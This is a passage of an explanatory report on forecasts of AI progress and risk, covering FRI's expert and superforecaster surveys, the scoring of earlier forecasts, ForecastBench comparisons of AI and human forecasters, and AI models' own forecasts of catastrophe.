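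Bouchard's original complaint was instead that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher, slowly and with occasional help. Bouchard thought the lack of a slower option would lead panelists to expect faster progress, and noted that forecasters on the website Metaculus did not expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032.

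One of the report's authors replied that panelists were choosing the best match, so "slow" also covered any future with less progress than the scenario described. Adding more scenarios would have made the survey longer. Some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. The author agreed that FRI should have included the words "best matching" in reporting the results.

That reply makes the answers easier to interpret, but it doesn't rule out the effect Bouchard feared. To measure it, FRI would have to show some panelists a different set of scenarios. Later events have mostly contradicted Bouchard's claim that the slow scenario required too much progress, at least for software. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that experts and superforecasters had both underestimated progress over the previous 18 months, though this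 is less relevant to robots that load dishwashers.

### Expectations in 2026

In its eighth wave of questions, in April and May 2026, FRI repeated a question from the first survey about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over the ten levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these average probabilities for the top three levels:

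| AI's impact by 2040 | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, which halved the gap between them. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25. These changes are small given how quickly AI advanced over the nine months. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% raised it by more than one level, and 11% lowered it by more than one level.

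The same wave included a question on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that people use in many ways. FRI defined it as a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

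The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panelists would agree that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert's central date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a central date of 2047.

The experts' median forecast is a 50% chance of AGI by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065, but these figures apply only if the panel agrees that AGI exists at some point this century. The experts put the chance of that at 80%. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 0.8 × 50% = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 75% = 60% by 2065, so the year with even odds lies between 2050 and 2065.

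The definition also makes the date later than a looser one would, because an AI that outperformed almost every lawyer, programmer and accountant would not meet it if it lagged in a single non-physical occupation. FRI asked for a probability this time, which avoids the confusion over the 23%, but the answer still depends partly on how panelists expect one another to judge the evidence.

LEAP's experts have already underestimated AI progress on some nearer-term questions, which is another reason to treat these dates cautiously. In late 2025, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a test of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, an OpenAI model reached that score soon after the survey closed.

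### The risk of catastrophe

In Wave 9, in May and June 2026, FRI asked panelists for the probability that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, using the XPT's threshold of more than 10% of humanity dying within five years. Panelists also gave forecasts for two cases of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains an assistant to human workers, and in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. FRI's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the overall figures below, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives those for the two cases.

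| Median expert's probability of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| If progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The overall 5% is less than half of the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. LEAP drew on a broader list of people than the XPT, which included many effective altruists, so the lower figure doesn't mean that experts have become less worried since 2022.

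The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 10% overall and 15% if AI progress is rapid. FRI also calculated how much of the total risk each panelist attributed to AI. The median expert's share was about 30% if progress is slow and 67% if it is rapid. Panelists disagreed about this share partly because they differed on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some thought AI would be so involved in every kind of catastrophe that it was hard to imagine one without it, while others saw the dangers other than AI as large risks in their own right.

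The forecast risk by 2100 is five times as high with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. These are conditional forecasts, which do not show what causes what, so slowing AI down would not necessarily remove four fifths of the risk. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives an example from American politics. Forecasters might expect a weaker economy in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 elections, even if they don't think Democrats harm the economy, because voters may turn to the Democrats when the economy is already bad.

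The same could be true of AI. Imagine that the danger depends entirely on whether the great powers are locked in an arms race, with an 11% risk of catastrophe if they are and a 1% risk if they aren't. Imagine also that an arms race makes governments pour money into AI, so that there is a race in 90% of the futures with rapid progress and in only 10% of those with slow progress. The two conditional forecasts are then:

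- If progress is rapid: 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%
- If progress is slow: 0.1 × 11% + 0.9 × 1% = 2%

These figures exactly match the panel's for 2100, but in this hypothetical world the speed of progress doesn't affect the risk, so slowing AI down without ending the arms race would save no lives.

LEAP's panelists don't seem to think this is the full explanation. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress itself raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. The survey can't show how much of the fivefold difference they would attribute to speed alone. To find out, FRI would have to ask for the risk under each speed while holding other conditions fixed, such as rivalry between states and the strictness of regulation. Ten such conditions, each either present or absent, would make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a person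 to work through.

Wave 9 also covered a much smaller kind of disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035. For the experts, that implies a roughly 31% chance of one by 2035.

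A single bad train crash can reach this threshold's death toll of 50, but very few disasters of any kind reach its cost of $100 billion. Panelists most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and less often from military systems. The 62% is therefore compatible with the 2% for a global catastrophe by 2050, which would have to kill more than 800 million people at today's population.

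The next wave, in June and July 2026, covered the benefits of AI, again with forecasts for slow and rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026) reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The same panel, which put the risk of an AI catastrophe after rapid progress at 10%, expected life expectancy in the United States, now 79, to reach 85 by 2100 if progress is slow and 95 if it is rapid.

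These comparisons need the same caution as the ones about risk. Many panelists doubted that drugs discovered with AI would greatly reduce deaths from the three diseases in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep the death toll high. Several thought AI might help by making poor regions richer, but the panel expected the extra growth to go mainly to countries that are already rich. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert expected growth in 2050 to be 5% in advanced economies, more than double the recent rate, and close to 6% in emerging and developing ones, about their average in the 2000s. Some panelists feared that robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poor countries of the usual way out of poverty.

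Hardly anyone expected people to feel much better about their lives. On the Gallup World Poll's scale from 0 to 10, average life satisfaction worldwide was 5.44 in 2025, and most of the median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Panelists pointed out that neither the 2008 financial crisis nor the COVID-19 pandemic had moved the average much.

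## How the forecasts have scored, and how AI forecasters compare

By September 2025, FRI knew the outcomes of 38 short-range questions, on subjects from AI benchmarks to the price of hydrogen, from its 2022 tournament, the XPT. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were about equally accurate. FRI's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored much worse, 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

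Individual participants still failed to beat the forecasts anyone could make by assuming no change or extending the current trend. Both methods do well on rare events that don't happen and on quantities that change slowly, and the XPT had many questions of both kinds. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend forecast.

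### Four surprises about AI

The two groups differed most clearly on AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
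| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts did better on all four, though they also gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. The four questions are not independent tests, because all four outcomes depended on the same improvement in language models, and anyone who underestimated it in 2022 was likely to get them all wrong.

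Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so their more accurate AI forecasts may partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

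### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. FRI had hoped that short-range scores would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but they didn't. These results count against the idea that people who worry about extinction, or people who don't, are simply bad forecasters.

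It does not rule out a modest relationship. Participants' scores were close together, and luck plays a large part in any score based on 38 questions. Luck shrinks a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the scores)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting skill. If it is 25% and the true correlation between skill and low estimates of risk is 0.3, FRI should expect to observe a correlation of about 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15. With 110 participants, roughly the number who finished the tournament, a correlation has to reach about 0.19 to be statistically significant, so FRI would more likely than not have missed it.

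Even a strong correlation would not have shown whether skill at three-year questions carries over to questions about 2100. The next large group of XPT questions, which resolve in 2030, will allow a test of forecasts made eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

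### The Riemann hypothesis and other early answers

In August and September 2025, FRI asked LEAP's experts about the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous mathematical problems of which people had solved only one. According to FRI's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving one, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. But a quarter of the experts put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and another quarter at 10% or less. Those with low estimates often argued that AI could apply known techniques but could not develop the new concepts these problems require.

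AI solved two of them within 15 months. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). The next day, independent mathematicians announced that several proof-checkers had verified every step.

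Forecasters were still surprised in 2026. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters that summer gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Williams reports that LEAP's superforecasters later put the chance of a further solution by the end of the year at 10%.

The median expert's 10% forecast for 2027 will probably get an excellent score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises it. Clay requires publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution from September 2026 cannot count before September 2028. If the 2027 question resolves as "no", a 10% forecast gets a Brier score (the squared error,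 where lower is better) of 0.01.

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, noticed the two-year rule and gave 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. If the institute recognises one of the solutions by 2030, he will score 0.36 on that date and the median expert 0.64. The Riemann proof might cause problems because Alpöge has not published it as a conventional paper, and because another mathematician, Alessandro Maria Masullo, has a 900-page draft proof that he wrote without AI. FRI's test for substantial assistance is whether five specialists would agree that the AI's part "likely could not have been produced without the AI".

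Events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five, so a single success cannot show that a 20% forecast was wrong, but it can show which of two forecasters deserves more trust. For someone who starts with equal confidence in both, the odds become the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened. If one expert gave a 50% chance that a problem would be solved by 2030 and another gave 10%, a recognised solution by then makes the odds 5 to 1 in favour of the first, or 83%. The XPT's experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6% and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by nearly 4 to 1. In FRI's 2023 study of people who disagreed about AI risk, however, the sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving a famous mathematical problem by 2030 and the concerned participants gave it only 10%, so the evidence on that question now favours the sceptics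 by 2 to 1.

LEAP's forecasts for software began to look too low even sooner. The testing organisation METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when FRI opened a survey on 20 April 2026. FRI reports that the median forecasts for the record at the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This exceeded the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

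A single new model had just doubled the record horizon. The median expert expected the horizon to reach 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Getting from 1.5 hours to 8 takes about 2.4 doublings, so the experts' date implies one doubling about every 20 months.

In his October 2026 review of forecasts, Todd found the same tendency, most strongly among superforecasters and the public. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. Todd himself had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems,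 by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

Some forecasts have been more accurate. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by the research group Epoch AI, reviews a survey about that year's benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The one large miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 points too low. These forecasts looked only a year ahead, and a mistake about the rate of growth leads to larger errors over longer periods. Alexander also notes that some forecasting specialists doubt that forecasters have any special problem with AI.

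### ForecastBench

AI models have meanwhile become forecasters themselves. FRI tests them on ForecastBench, which regularly issues new questions of two kinds:

- FRI generates dataset questions automatically from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.
- It takes market questions from forecasting platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

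Epoch AI points out that the answers cannot have been in the models' training data, because nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

FRI compares AI models with the median forecast of a group of superforecasters who took part once, in 2024. The models now answer different questions, so FRI adjusts Brier scores for difficulty. As a simplified example, suppose the superforecasters scored 0.10 on questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.16, and a model scored 0.08 on questions where a typical forecaster would score 0.12. The model has the better raw score, but the superforecasters rank higher because they beat the typical forecaster's score by 0.06, while the model beat it by 0.04. The result depends on how well FRI can estimate the difficulty of questions that the superforecasters never saw.

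In October 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, called the gap modest and named GPT-4.5 as the best model, with a score of 0.101. Nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits a question into smaller ones, searches for current information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning.

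A finding that an AI system is statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters does not show that it is equally good. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, which means that a system exactly as good as the superforecasters would fall at least this far behind them by chance about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16, so the case for equality is weaker for those systems. The Forecasting Research Institute says the results fit parity better than superiority, and warns that its comparison with the 2024 group becomes less reliable over time. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters.

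People disagree about which side the comparison favours. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post on the EA Forum thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set a single model against the median of a crowd. In the XPT, taking the median greatly improved accuracy, which supports this objection. The objection applies less to Cassi's system, which also combines several forecasts.

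Good Judgment, the company that grew out of Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, thinks the comparison is unfair to the humans. It sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the 2024 group worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, while superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. The company would also prefer questions that come from decision-makers. It considers one of the market questions, whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, a matter of looking things up in a database.

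The most damaging objection to ForecastBench is that forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the current price, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. On market questions, 442 did worse than the price they were shown, and none beat it once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. A forecaster who copied the price would therefore have done about as well as anyone, so the market questions provide little evidence about whether humans or machines have better judgment.

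Good Judgment had also complained about how FRI presented the superforecasters' opinion of the benchmark. In February 2026 FRI published a summary that called them "the most bullish group", because their median forecast had AI beating the benchmark by 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points to the full report, in which many forecasters doubted that such a win would mean much. They mentioned the old human baseline, the many questions about weather, sport and finance, and the chance that one of the many AI systems entered might win by luck. Good Judgment is right that people can expect AI to pass a test soon and still think little of the test. But the passage it quotes from the summary does say that the achievement's significance "is debated".

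Metaculus runs a fairer contest, in which professional forecasters and AI bots compete directly in the same season. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The professionals' lead was 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. Good Judgment's July article cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals led every quarterly contest "by a large margin", but that was no longer true in 2026.

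Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026). He now thinks judgment matters less than he had assumed, because people often use it to avoid research that would take too long, and an AI model can do in half an hour what would take him a week.

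### AI models on the risk of catastrophe

In September 2026 FRI began publishing AI models' forecasts of catastrophe on a dashboard called the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO). It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with at most one from each model family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic. AIRO reports the unweighted median of the four models' probabilities. FRI compares these forecasts with the LEAP experts' answers to a similar question.

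| AI-caused catastrophe killing at least 10% of humanity | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

For 2050 the models' forecasts ran from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four forecasts is the average of the middle two, and since neither of these exceeds 7.5%, both must be at least 4.5%. So three of the models gave more than twice the experts' estimate, while Opus 5 gave less than the experts did. AIRO's 6% is higher even than the 5% that, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the experts gave assuming rapid AI progress.

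The three high forecasts provide weaker confirmation than three independent experts would. Two companies built all four models, and the models were probably trained on much of the same writing about AI risk, which may include FRI's own surveys.

FRI relies mainly on ForecastBench to argue that AIRO should be taken seriously. It says parity with superforecasters gives "some basis" for thinking AI forecasting may now be the best available. The models can also answer far more questions than people can and take account of news almost immediately. In AIRO, for example, each model forecasts how capable the leading AI will be in six months, and then how the risks would change if progress were faster than expected. When the models assumed a capability score at the 75th percentile of their own forecasts, their estimated probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would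 take 0.47% to about 0.67%.

However, AIRO uses none of the systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind that FRI named when it announced parity. FRI picks AIRO's models for their general ability, not their forecasting records. This difference may soon matter less, since Alexander estimates that general models are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

It is harder to infer from short-range accuracy how well forecasters can predict rare catastrophes decades away. Scoring cannot settle whether 2% or 6% was the better forecast for 2050, because there will be only one outcome to score. Forecasters' record on AI progress doesn't help choose between the two either. Both people and models have tended to underestimate that progress, and if faster progress means more danger, as LEAP's experts believe, both estimates could be too low.

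About a year before Alexander wrote in November 2026, FRI found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, apparently because they didn't fully understand what a conditional forecast was. The specialists he spoke to thought the models had since improved but were still behind the best superforecasters. FRI is preparing a new test and also using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This lets them check forecasts about cause and effect, which they can't do with real policies. AIRO's launch paper already includes preliminary forecasts of how different policies would affect the risk of catastrophe.
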